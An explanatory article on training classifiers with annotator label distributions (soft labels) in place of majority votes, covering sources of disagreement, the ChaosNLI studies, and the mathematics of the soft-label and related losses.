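# Learning from label distributions instead of majority vote

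## What does a majority vote throw away?

Learning from label distributions is a form of supervised machine learning that trains a model on how a group of people divided over the right label for an item, not only on the label most of them chose. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that already have answers, called labels, such as photographs paired with the name of the animal in them or social-media posts marked "hateful" or "not hateful". The people who supply the labels, called annotators, often disagree about the same item. Dataset builders usually settle the disagreement by a vote before training, so the model receives one label per item and no record of the other votes.

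### From several answers to one

The simplest way to label a dataset is to have one expert do all of it. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, explains that large projects gave this up because one person cannot label enough items and that person's biases go straight into the data. Many language datasets therefore used two or three experts per item, then reduced their answers to a single "gold" label in a step called adjudication. Crowdsourcing, in which people recruited online label items for small payments, is faster and costs a fraction as much as using experts. It also made large panels affordable. For example, CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 tiny photographs, has about 51 answers for each picture.

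Dataset creators have to decide what to do when annotators disagree. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Among those that had to combine several annotations into one label, 34% reported a majority vote, 14% had a skilled annotator decide by hand and 1% used a statistical model of annotator reliability. The method was unknown for another 46%, so majority voting is probably more common than the 34% suggests. A recent example is *BenCoDiC* (2026), a cyberbullying corpus drawn from Bengali political news discussion. Three annotators labelled each sample, a majority vote fixed the primary label, and three domain experts then reviewed it.

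### Majority labels and soft labels

The majority label of an item is the label that most of its annotators chose. As a training target, it is a hard label, which puts all the probability on one answer, while a soft label may spread it over several. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) represents both kinds of target as a list of K probabilities that add up to 1, where K is the number of possible labels. The most direct way to make a soft label from human answers is to give each label k the value n_k / n, where n is the number of annotators who labeled the item and n_k is the number who chose k.

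Suppose five annotators judge whether two posts are hateful. All five call the first post hateful, but only three call the second hateful. The majority label is "hateful" both times, while the soft labels, with "hateful" listed first, are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4). Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, make the same point about the severity of cyberbullying. A comment that three annotators call moderate and two call severe goes into training as if all five had called it moderate.

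The goal is usually to learn about more people than these five. An item's label distribution gives the probability of each label across the whole population of possible annotators. The soft label estimates this distribution, much as an opinion poll estimates the views of an electorate, but five answers give only a rough estimate. Each label's share can change only in steps of 0.2. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the report of a competition on learning from disagreement, notes that an odd number of annotators can never produce an even split, even when the population is evenly divided. A soft label also records how many annotators were in the minority, but not which ones. If the same two annotators vote together against the other three on every post, the soft labels are the same as if a different pair dissented each time.

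Entropy puts a single number on how divided the answers are. For a soft label with shares p_k it is

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A share of zero contributes nothing. For (1, 0) the result is 0 bits. For (0.6, 0.4) it is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971 bits. The highest possible value with two labels is 1 bit, at an even split, so by this measure a 3-2 vote is close to maximal disagreement.

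| Votes | Majority label | Soft label | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | hateful | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 4-1 | hateful | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.722 |
| 3-2 | hateful | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.971 |

With three or more labels, entropy also depends on how the dissenters divided. If three annotators choose "mild" and the other two both choose "severe", the entropy is again 0.971 bits. If one of those two chooses "moderate" instead, the entropy rises to 1.371 bits, but the majority label is still "mild".

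### What the target does to a model's probabilities

A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, normally outputs a probability for each label. Training adjusts the model to lower a loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit the targets. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target labels. If the target is the majority label, the cross-entropy on the 3-2 post keeps falling as the probability of "hateful" rises past 0.6, and it reaches its minimum only at 1, just as it does for the unanimous post. If the target is (0.6, 0.4), the two votes for "not hateful" also count, and the loss is lowest when the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.6.

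Training on majority votes pushes a model towards certainty on every item. This can make the model overconfident, meaning that it is right less often than its predicted probabilities suggest. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

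A classifier's calibration can be measured against how often its answers are correct or how often annotators chose each label, and the two can give opposite results. Suppose 100 posts each received a 3-2 vote for "hateful", and a model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.6 every time. If the majority label counts as correct, the model is always right and therefore badly underconfident. Measured against the annotators' choices, its probabilities are exact. A model that gives 0.99 every time looks nearly perfect by the first measure but far too confident by the second. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) observe that researchers commonly judge correctness against the majority label, and argue that this is theoretically problematic for tasks on which people inherently disagree.

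### One true answer, or several defensible ones

Consensus methods assume that each item has one true answer and that annotators' errors obscure it. If so, voting is a good way to correct those errors. When five annotators choose between two labels, each with an 80% chance of being right, and err independently, the majority is correct about 94% of the time. That figure depends on independence, and majority voting also treats all annotators as equally reliable, as Klie and colleagues note. Truth-inference models, which go back to Dawid and Skene (1979), instead weight each vote by the annotator's estimated pattern of errors. However, *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) classes them as methods that still assume a single hidden label per item, so they too return a consensus.

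The assumption fits some datasets much better than others. Uma and colleagues compared majority labels with the reference labels of several collections. The two matched for 99.21% of the pictures in CIFAR-10H, but for only 76.9% in LabelMe, a set of photographs of streets, coasts, forests and other scenes. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in effort, since LabelMe has about 2.5 answers per photograph, and annotators who scored below 75% were removed from CIFAR-10H. But the LabelMe categories also overlap. They include "street", "inside city" and "tall building", and a photograph of a city street with a tower in it fits all three. When Uma and colleagues merged the eight categories into three broad ones, the match rose to 95%. An annotator who picks "inside city" for a photograph with the reference label "street" may have made no mistake for more votes to correct.

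The alternative is to assume that people can reasonably give different answers, which makes the label distribution itself worth learning. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contrasts treating annotators as noisy sensors of an objective truth with treating the combination of their labels as a problem of social choice, like an election. In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term that much of the field now uses for plausible variation between annotations. Human label variation occurs when the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people genuinely disagree, or more than one answer is correct. It excludes errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold. On this account, a single ground truth makes sense for questions on which annotators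 largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird, but often makes no sense for questions such as whether a comment is toxic.

Annotators disagree both because their judgments differ and because they make mistakes. In three language-annotation projects that Uma and colleagues review, annotator error accounted for between 15% and 30% of the disagreements examined. A soft label counts these errors along with the considered judgments, and a reader can't tell from a 3-2 split alone whether it came from a mistake or a real difference in judgment.

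### Where disagreement comes from

Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the item, the task and the annotator. An item can be ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether "a laughing boy is reaching for a balloon" implies that he is playing with it. A task can offer choices that are not clearly distinct, as the LabelMe categories do. Annotators can also hold different views. One tweet in a dataset on sexism mentions a woman who said that people assume she is angry because she is Latina, and annotators agreed very little on whether tweets like it were sexist.

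How much disagreement a majority vote discards depends heavily on the instructions annotators receive. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive instructions, which ask annotators to apply a rubric, from descriptive instructions, which invite personal judgment. The researchers tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with three groups of 20 annotators. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance), was 0.20 in the descriptive group and 0.78 in the prescriptive group. A control group that received the prescriptive question and a short definition,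 without the detailed guidelines, reached only 0.15, so the guidelines seem to have raised agreement, rather than the wording of the question. The contrast may be smaller on ordinary material, since the researchers chose only posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one.

How to treat a 3-2 vote therefore depends on the instructions. If the annotators were given a rubric, the split suggests that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the dataset's makers can fix either problem. If they were asked for their personal judgment, the split may simply reflect what people think, though it could still come from error. Rubrics do not remove all disagreement. In the cyberbullying corpus that Bisharat and colleagues studied, the annotators had a rubric, yet all five chose the same severity for only 4.1% of the comments.

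### When a consensus label is enough

A consensus label suffices when only the top answer matters and that answer is well established, as with most CIFAR-10H pictures. A similar case is a social media company that wants software to apply its written content policy consistently. Röttger and colleagues recommend prescriptive annotation for such uses. Even in these cases, training on the majority label may not work best. *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) cites earlier research in which learning the whole distribution and then reporting its most likely label often gave better results than learning the top label directly.

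Majority labels are less useful when the probabilities themselves matter, for instance to a moderator who wants to know how contested a comment is. A model can learn some uncertainty from these labels, because similar posts sometimes get different ones, but it learns how often "hateful" wins the vote rather than what share of people choose it. If 80% of the population would call each of a set of similar posts hateful, majority votes by panels of five will label about 94% of those posts hateful, and larger panels will bring the figure closer to 100%.

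Majority voting is worst at representing a minority with a consistent view. Random labeling errors tend to cancel out. But if 40% of the population finds a certain kind of joke hateful and the rest do not, a large panel will label nearly every such joke "not hateful", and the training data will contain almost no sign of the objection.

In close cases, the majority label also depends partly on chance. If 60% of the population would call a post hateful, a majority of five randomly drawn annotators will still label it "not hateful" about 32% of the time. A model trained on that label is trained to treat the less common view as the only correct answer.

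## Does disagreement persist when many people are asked?

Researchers have asked 50 or 100 people to label the same items to learn whether split votes come from careless mistakes or from real differences in judgment. Much of this work uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### A task with three labels

An NLI item consists of a premise and a hypothesis. Annotators take the premise as true and label the hypothesis "entailment" if it follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with it, or "neutral" if the premise leaves the matter open. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, explained the task to annotators with a premise about a woman on a beach. That premise entails that she is outside, contradicts that she is in her living room, and is neutral on whether her hair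 is brown.

Other items divide careful readers. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, discuss a premise in which a speaker complains that a place is too small and says about 40,000 people squeezed into it. The hypothesis is that the place doesn't hold many people. Three of five annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. The speaker is probably talking about a stadium. A reader who trusts the complaint will choose entailment, because the place holds few people for a stadium, while a reader who thinks 40,000 is a lot of people anywhere will choose contradiction.

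The task allows both readings. In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true. NLI researchers generally use a looser definition, under which the hypothesis follows if a typical reader would infer that it is most likely true. A majority label summarizes these judgments fairly only if people tend to draw inferences in the same way, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether they do.

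### Fifty judgments per item

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed each pair to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. The annotators moved a slider between "definitely not true" (recorded as −50) and "definitely true" (50) instead of choosing a label. The researchers then removed people whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's or who gave too few usable answers. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. Because people use sliders differently, the researchers rescaled each person's ratings to a common mean and spread.

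If everyone perceives the same answer and errs at random, the ratings should form a single bell curve around that answer, with a wider curve for harder items. Two readings of the sentence should instead produce two clusters. A Gaussian mixture model can represent either case. It gives a rating x the probability density

p(x) = Σ w_k N(x; μ_k, σ_k²)

where each N is a bell curve with its own mean μ_k and variance σ_k², and the weights w_k add up to 1. For every pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one model with a single curve and another that could use as many curves as the data seemed to need. Extra curves can easily fit accidents in the ratings, so the researchers held back ten ratings per pair and compared how probable each model made those.

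For most pairs, the second model, which uses several curves, did no better than the first, so one answer was enough to describe the ratings. But for 20% of the pairs, the second model had a second cluster with a weight above 0.2, and it rarely had a third of any size. Where the models differed, the second nearly always predicted the held-out ratings better. In one of the divided items, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something is necessarily forceful.

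The test assumes that random error follows a bell curve. Ratings that pile up at one end of a slider don't fit that shape, so a second curve may sometimes describe the pile-up instead of a second opinion. The test also cannot distinguish a second reading from a mistake that many people share.

Disagreement grew when annotators were given more context. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree about isolated sentences because they fill in the missing context differently. They built new items and showed them as single words, as sentences, or with a full paragraph as the premise. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Fatigue could explain some of the increase, since longer texts are more tiring to judge. However, the advantage of the model with several curves also grew between words and sentences, and fatigue alone should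 widen a single cluster without splitting it. The researchers call the result exploratory.

They also tested whether NLI models already reproduced human disagreement, since a classifier gives a probability to every label. They trained BERT, a leading language model of the time, on the original labels and examined only the 289 pairs for which its top answer matched both the original label and the new majority. Even on these pairs, the cross-entropy between BERT's probabilities and the human answers was 0.37, compared with 0.03 for answers drawn at random from BERT's own probabilities. BERT's uncertainty depended mostly on which dataset a pair came from. It spread its probability over several labels for nearly every pair in one dataset and put it on a single label for most pairs in another.

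### One hundred labels per item

The slider makes these results hard to compare with ordinary labels. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the original labels and collected 100 new annotations for each of 4,645 items. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, draws on SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and MNLI, whose premises come from sources such as fiction and telephone calls. It also draws on αNLI, in which annotators pick which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

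Some disagreements largely disappeared when more people answered, but others persisted. One SNLI premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original five annotators favored entailment by three to two, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. Another premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The original vote was also three to two for entailment, and the new annotators split 50-50 between entailment and neutral.

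The new majority differed from the original label for 25.0% of the SNLI items, 31.8% of the MNLI items and 10.6% of the αNLI items. The first two figures are high partly because Nie and colleagues chose SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. Sampling error alone could produce rates this high. When an item has two plausible labels, the probability that a 3-2 vote favors the less popular one equals the share of the population that would choose it. In the MNLI items that Jiang and de Marneffe studied, the most popular label averaged roughly 65 votes out of 100, so about a third of the original majorities should have favored a less popular label.

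To test whether the 100 votes were repeatable, Nie and colleagues recruited a second group of entirely different people to label 200 items from each set. They compared the two groups' label shares using Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and rises as they diverge.

| Dataset | Distance between two groups of 100 people | Smallest distance for a 2020 model | Distance for equal probabilities |
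|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.061 | 0.220 | 0.383 |
| MNLI | 0.070 | 0.306 | 0.302 |
| αNLI | 0.042 | 0.213 | 0.321 |

Two random samples of 100 from the same population would typically differ by about 0.04 with two labels and up to about 0.06 with three, so the groups differed little more than expected by chance. Their majority labels were less stable than their label shares. The two groups had the same majority label for 97% of the αNLI items and 94% of the SNLI items, but only 86% of the MNLI items.

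### Models on the same items

The model scores in the table are now mainly of historical interest. Nie and colleagues tested nine models, including BERT and its successors, all trained on the usual single labels. Accuracy against the majority of the new labels fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. On MNLI, no model matched the human label distribution better than assigning each label a probability of one third. Larger models were more accurate but not consistently closer to the human distribution.

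In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama and Mistral models of several sizes. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, chose the new majority label for 69.7% of the MNLI items and 67.3% of the SNLI items. The best 2020 model had scored 63.5% and 78.7%, but it had trained on the task, while Llama saw at most a few examples in its prompt. Accuracy still fell as human disagreement rose. Unlike the 2020 models, larger models came closer to the human distribution than smaller ones, though they remained much further from it than a second group of people. Madaan and colleagues also read 40 MNLI items on which the largest model had been marked wrong and found that all of them were open to some interpretation.

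Using many models at once doesn't close the gap. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 language models each choose one label for 1,000 items from each ChaosNLI set, then compared the models' pooled choices with the 100 human votes. If h_k is the share of people who chose label k, the expected squared error of m randomly drawn human votes is J/m, where J is the average of 1 − Σ h_k² over all items. The models are therefore as accurate as J/E human votes, where E is their squared error. For MNLI, J is about 0.454 and E is 0.197, so the 32 models were as accurate as 2.3 votes. The figures were 3.8 for SNLI and 3.4 for αNLI, so five annotators should do better than all 32 models together on any of the three sets. Adding more models of the same kind would barely help, because they share many errors. Each model gave only its single best answer, so the experiment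 doesn't show how well one model's probabilities might match the human shares.

### Why readers reach different answers

Jiang and de Marneffe studied why people disagree, which stable label shares don't show. They examined 450 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and 60 others that had no majority among their original five votes. They identified ten reasons and grouped them by whether the disagreement came from the sentences, the guidelines or the annotators' habits. The counts below cover the ChaosNLI items, and one item can have several reasons.

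| Source | Reason | Items | Example of what divides annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Probable inference | 165 | Does a nod mean that someone agrees? |
| Sentences | Word meaning | 124 | Do "technological advances" include advances in electronics? |
| Sentences | Implicature | 24 | Does "some" imply "not all"? |
| Sentences | Imperfect text | 22 | What does a sentence fragment mean? |
| Sentences | Presupposition | 12 | Does asking "What changed?" rule out that nothing changed? |
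| Guidelines | Coreference | 75 | Do both sentences mean the same prime minister? |
| Guidelines | Question as hypothesis | 15 | Can one question follow from another? |
| Guidelines | Time reference | 12 | Is the hypothesis about the time before or after a product's release? |
| Habits | Small additions | 51 | Does it matter that the hypothesis adds "said the report"? |
| Habits | High word overlap | 8 | Does a hypothesis follow because it repeats the premise's words? |

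One researcher developed the list of ten reasons for disagreement using 400 items. That researcher and a second then classified 110 new items without needing another category. Their agreement was 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, so classifying the reasons for disagreement is also partly a matter of judgment.

Jiang and de Marneffe distinguish two ways a 60-40 split can arise. Every reader may be about 60% sure, as may happen when a character nods at a remark and the hypothesis is that he agrees with it. Or 60% of readers may be certain of one interpretation and 40% certain of another. The label distribution is the same in both cases. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) provides some evidence that differences between people are the more common cause. Annotators could choose several labels for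 an item, yet 83% of responses contained only one. This doesn't prove that the annotators were certain, since people may pick one label out of habit. The study also found variation on items that had originally received unanimous votes.

### Could it be carelessness?

Crowdworkers earn more by working fast, so some of the disagreement could come from inattention. Nie and colleagues screened for this with easy items on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed. Candidates had to answer five of them correctly before they could start, and about 40% of those for SNLI and MNLI failed. Those who passed practiced on 10 to 12 more. During the real work, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% or who missed four in a row.

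The remaining annotators answered about 92% of the easy items correctly, so even screened workers made some mistakes. Jiang and de Marneffe found no reason for disagreement in 11 of their first 400 items, yet an average of 16 people in 100 still disagreed with the majority on those 11. A minority of 10 or 15 votes in ChaosNLI may therefore consist mostly of mistakes. Mistakes at that rate can't explain a 50-50 split, unless people make them far more often on difficult sentences.

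The second group of annotators does not rule out carelessness. If 10% of people misread an item, roughly 10% of the next group will misread it too, and the label shares will match. Repeating the survey shows that the shares are stable, but not that each answer is defensible. Even the majority can be careless. In one item, the premise is that something sounds convincing when a town's white residents say it, and the hypothesis is that those residents find it convincing. The premise gives no indication of what they think, but 68 of 100 annotators chose entailment, perhaps because the two sentences share so many words.

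Asking people to explain or discuss their answers can reveal errors that counting votes can't. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes inference items on which annotators disagreed because some had trouble imagining a different scenario, and suggests that they could have reached a consensus through discussion. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset of 500 items, four annotators explained their labels and then judged their own and one another's explanations. By rejecting some explanations, they identified errors that had looked like ordinary disagreement, but they still did not agree on one label for every item.

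## How is a model trained on a distribution of labels?

A classifier can learn from soft labels with the same architecture. Only the target in the cross-entropy loss changes, from the majority label to the soft label.

### The soft-label loss

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one score per label, z_1 to z_K. The scores can be any numbers, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

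q_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If p_k is the share of annotators who chose label k, the cross-entropy for the item is

L = −Σ p_k ln q_k

For a majority label, one p_k is 1 and the others are 0, so the loss is just −ln of the probability that the model gives that label. To find where the loss is lowest for any soft label, it helps to split it in two:

L = −Σ p_k ln p_k + Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

The left-hand sum is the entropy of the soft label, which does not depend on the model. The right-hand sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predictions q are from the target p. It equals −Σ p_k ln(q_k / p_k). Since ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1, Σ p_k ln(q_k / p_k) is at most Σ p_k (q_k / p_k − 1), which is at most 0. The KL divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q_k = p_k for every label, which is where the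 loss reaches its minimum.

That minimum lies at the observed shares, and the shares among five annotators may differ from the population's. However, because the loss is linear in p, averaging it over all the panels that might have labelled the item replaces each p_k with the population's share and moves the minimum to the label distribution. Training on many similar items labelled by different panels therefore pulls the model towards the label distribution. A network large enough to memorize individual items may instead fit the chance variation in each panel's labels.

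The loss also has a simple gradient, the slope that tells the training algorithm how to change each score. Because the shares add up to 1, the loss equals ln Σ exp(z_j) − Σ p_k z_k, and differentiating gives

∂L/∂z_k = q_k − p_k

or prediction minus target. Gao, Xing and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Label Distribution Learning with Label Ambiguity*, derive the same result for image networks. Training lowers a score when the model gives its label more probability than the target does, and raises it when the model gives less.

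Suppose a model assigns (0.9, 0.1) to the post that three of five annotators called hateful. The last column below shows the probability of "hateful" after subtracting the gradient from both scores once.

| Target | Current loss | Lowest possible loss | Gradient on the "hateful" score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label (0.6, 0.4) | 0.984 | 0.673 | +0.3 | 0.83 |
| Majority label (1, 0) | 0.105 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.92 |

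The soft label makes the model less confident, and the majority label makes it more confident. In a real network, the update changes the weights that produce the scores, so one step also affects the predictions for other posts.

The 0.673 is the entropy of a 3-2 vote in natural logarithms, equivalent to the 0.971 bits given earlier. Even a perfect model has this much loss on the post. A high average loss can therefore mean that the annotators were divided rather than that the model is bad, so it helps to subtract the entropy before comparing losses across datasets.

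### Votes as separate examples

Repeated labelling keeps every vote as its own training example, so the 3-2 post appears five times, three times as "hateful" and twice as "not hateful". If n_k of the n votes went to label k, the average loss over the votes is

(1/n) Σ_v (−ln q_(y_v)) = −Σ (n_k / n) ln q_k

where y_v is the label in vote v. The right-hand side is the soft-label loss. In the example, each "hateful" vote has a gradient of −0.1 on the "hateful" score and each "not hateful" vote has +0.9. Their average is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.3, the same as in the table. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, left averaging out of their comparison of 14 training methods because it duplicates soft-label training.

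They tested replacing the average with the largest or smallest loss among an item's votes. Neither preserves the vote shares. When votes are split between two labels, the largest loss is lowest if the model predicts (0.5, 0.5), whether the vote was 3-2 or 4-1. The smallest loss falls to zero if the model becomes certain of any label that someone chose. Another variant, ambiguous labelling, counts each chosen label once, which also turns both 3-2 and 4-1 votes into (0.5, 0.5).

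Repeated labelling and soft labels differ when items have unequal numbers of votes. Repeated labelling adds up the losses of all votes, so an item with 50 votes counts ten times as much as an item with five. Soft-label training normally counts them equally. This matters when the model cannot match every item exactly, which can happen because similar items depend on the same weights. Suppose a model cannot tell two posts apart. One received three "hateful" votes out of five and the other 45 out of 50. Soft-label training leads the model to give both posts a 0.75 probability of being hateful, the average of 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated labelling leads to 48/55, or 0.87.

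If the two posts really have the same label distribution, 0.87 is the better estimate because it uses all 55 votes equally. But if the dataset's makers collected extra votes on certain posts, say to check the annotators' work, repeated labelling will fit those posts at the expense of the rest. Dividing each vote's loss by the number of votes on its item removes the difference between the two methods by giving every item equal weight. In CIFAR-10H the choice hardly matters, since every picture has between 47 and 63 votes.

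Even with equal numbers of votes, the two methods update the model differently. Training updates the model after each small batch of examples, and repeated labelling usually puts the votes on one item in different batches, so a "hateful" vote may affect one update and a "not hateful" vote a later one. These updates match those from soft labels on average but are noisier. Repeated labelling also takes more computation because it enlarges the dataset, by 100 times for ChaosNLI. However, Kurniawan and colleagues found that it sometimes did better than soft labels with a large language model.

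A model can also be trained on sampled labels. Each time an item comes up in training, the program draws one label at random, with probabilities equal to the label shares. The expected gradient is the same as when training on the full distribution, prediction minus target. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) argue for this kind of sampling in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They reason that a model should have a low expected loss on labels it has not seen, and if those labels come from people, the expected loss is the cross-entropy with the human distribution. Training on the most common label minimizes that loss only if everyone would choose that label.

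A single random vote per item therefore gives the right share for each answer on average, while majority labels take more votes to produce and exaggerate the more common answer. Single votes are noisy, however, so the model needs many similar items to average out the noise.

### Other losses

Some researchers report minimizing KL divergence instead of cross-entropy. When the target comes first, as in Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k), the two differ only by the target's entropy, which is constant, so they have identical gradients and produce the same model. KL divergence is easier to interpret because a perfect prediction scores zero.

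*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss to train language models on opinion polls. The prompt contains a survey question and describes a group, such as people who live in the southern United States. The model is trained to match its probabilities for the answer letters to the distribution of the group's actual answers. The researchers chose this direction of KL because it heavily penalizes a model for giving little probability to a common answer. On survey topics not seen in training, a trained Llama model with 70 billion parameters had an average distance of 0.094 from the real distributions, compared with 0.138 for the best prompt without training. The distance for another sample of respondents would be 0.031. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global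 Populations* (2025) applies the same loss to groups such as the people of a country.

*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) puts the model's distribution first instead, as Σ q_k ln(q_k / p_k). This loss is also zero at a perfect match, but its minimum is in a different place when a match is impossible. For the two indistinguishable posts with shares of 0.6 and 0.9, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.79, rather than the average of 0.75. It also becomes infinite if the model gives any probability to a label that no annotator chose. It therefore suits large surveys in which every answer was chosen by someone, but suits small panels only if the user first adds a little probability to the labels that no one chose.

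Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p_k ln(p_k / m_k) + ½ Σ q_k ln(q_k / m_k)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on an item and the model rightly gives that label a probability of 0.001, the cross-entropy is 6.9, and the mistake has a large influence on training. Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, propose a version of the divergence for data with many wrong labels. A mixing parameter adjusts it between cross-entropy and mean absolute error, which is more robust to such labels. This robustness is a drawback for contested items, because the loss gives less weight to sincere minority views as well as to mistakes.

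A joint objective trains a model on the soft label and the majority label together. In the version that Kurniawan and colleagues describe, two output layers share the rest of the network. One learns each label's share of the votes, the other learns the majority label, and the total loss is the sum of their cross-entropies. This is a reasonable choice when a system must output one label and also estimate how people divide. The output layers must be separate because adding the two losses on a single layer is the same as training on the average of the two targets. For a 3-2 vote, that average is (0.8, 0.2), halfway between the vote shares (0.6, 0.4) and the majority label (1, 0).

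None of these losses takes account of the order of the labels. Suppose every annotator rates a comment "mild" on a scale of mild, moderate and severe. A model that puts 0.6 on "mild" and 0.4 on "moderate" has a cross-entropy of 0.51, and so does a model that puts the 0.4 on "severe". Cumulative absolute distance separates them. It adds up the shares from the bottom of the scale and compares the running totals:

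CAD(P, Q) = Σ_n |F_P(n) − F_Q(n)|

where F_P(n) is the total share of labels 1 to n under the target and F_Q(n) is the same total for the model. The near miss scores 0.4 and the far miss 0.8. On a scale with equal steps, this is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves.

Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, trained a language model with this loss on sarcasm ratings from 1 to 6 and paraphrase ratings from −5 to 5. On sarcasm, the Wasserstein distance between its predictions and the annotators' ratings was 0.800, compared with 0.831 when they trained with a cumulative form of Jensen-Shannon divergence. This advantage is unsurprising because the training loss and the test score used the same formula. The paraphrase data was harder, with only four annotators and 11 possible ratings. The researchers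 warn that shares calculated from so few annotators are a noisy measure of opinion, and that a strict distance can penalize a smoother, more plausible prediction.

Whether repeated labelling still works also depends on the loss. The table shows the value of each loss for the prediction (0.9, 0.1) on the 3-2 post, and the probability of "hateful" that minimizes the average loss when the five votes are used as separate labels.

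| Loss | Loss at (0.9, 0.1) | Best probability with separate votes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.984 | 0.60 |
| KL, target first | 0.311 | 0.60 |
| KL, model first | 0.226 | none, always infinite |
| Squared error | 0.180 | 0.60 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.063 | 0.66 |
| Cumulative absolute distance | 0.300 | 1.00 |

All six losses are lowest at a prediction of 0.6 when the target is the full soft label. When each vote is a separate target, cross-entropy and squared error still recover the vote shares, but Jensen-Shannon shifts the prediction partway towards the majority. Cumulative distance shifts it fully to the majority, because this loss is lowest when all the probability is on the median vote. Very small panels resemble single votes, so cumulative distance is safest when many people have rated each item.

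### Label distribution learning

Researchers in machine learning and computer vision developed many of the same methods under the name label distribution learning. Geng (2014), in *Label Distribution Learning*, an article whose journal version appeared in 2016, sets out the general framework. For an item x and a complete set of labels y_1 to y_c, each label has a description degree d, which satisfies

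0 ≤ d(x, y_j) ≤ 1 and Σ_j d(x, y_j) = 1

The task is to learn a function that predicts the degree to which each of the c labels describes a new item. Geng fits this function by minimizing KL(target ‖ prediction), which is equivalent to minimizing the soft-label loss.

Ordinary classification is the special case in which one label has degree 1. In multi-label learning, an item can have several labels, such as "plant" and "sky" for a landscape, and each label either applies or does not. Geng represents this by dividing the degree equally among the labels that apply, so two labels get 0.5 each. A label distribution can also assign unequal degrees, for example to show that the picture is mostly sky. With c possible labels, there are c possible answers in single-label learning, 2^c − 1 in multi-label learning, and infinitely many in label distribution learning.

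Geng defines a label's description degree as the proportion of a full description of the item that the label accounts for. This need not be a share of annotators, and Geng states that it is not the probability that the label is correct. Every label with a degree above zero is correct, but some are more important than others. By contrast, a 3-2 split among annotators on whether a post is hateful may reflect two incompatible judgments.

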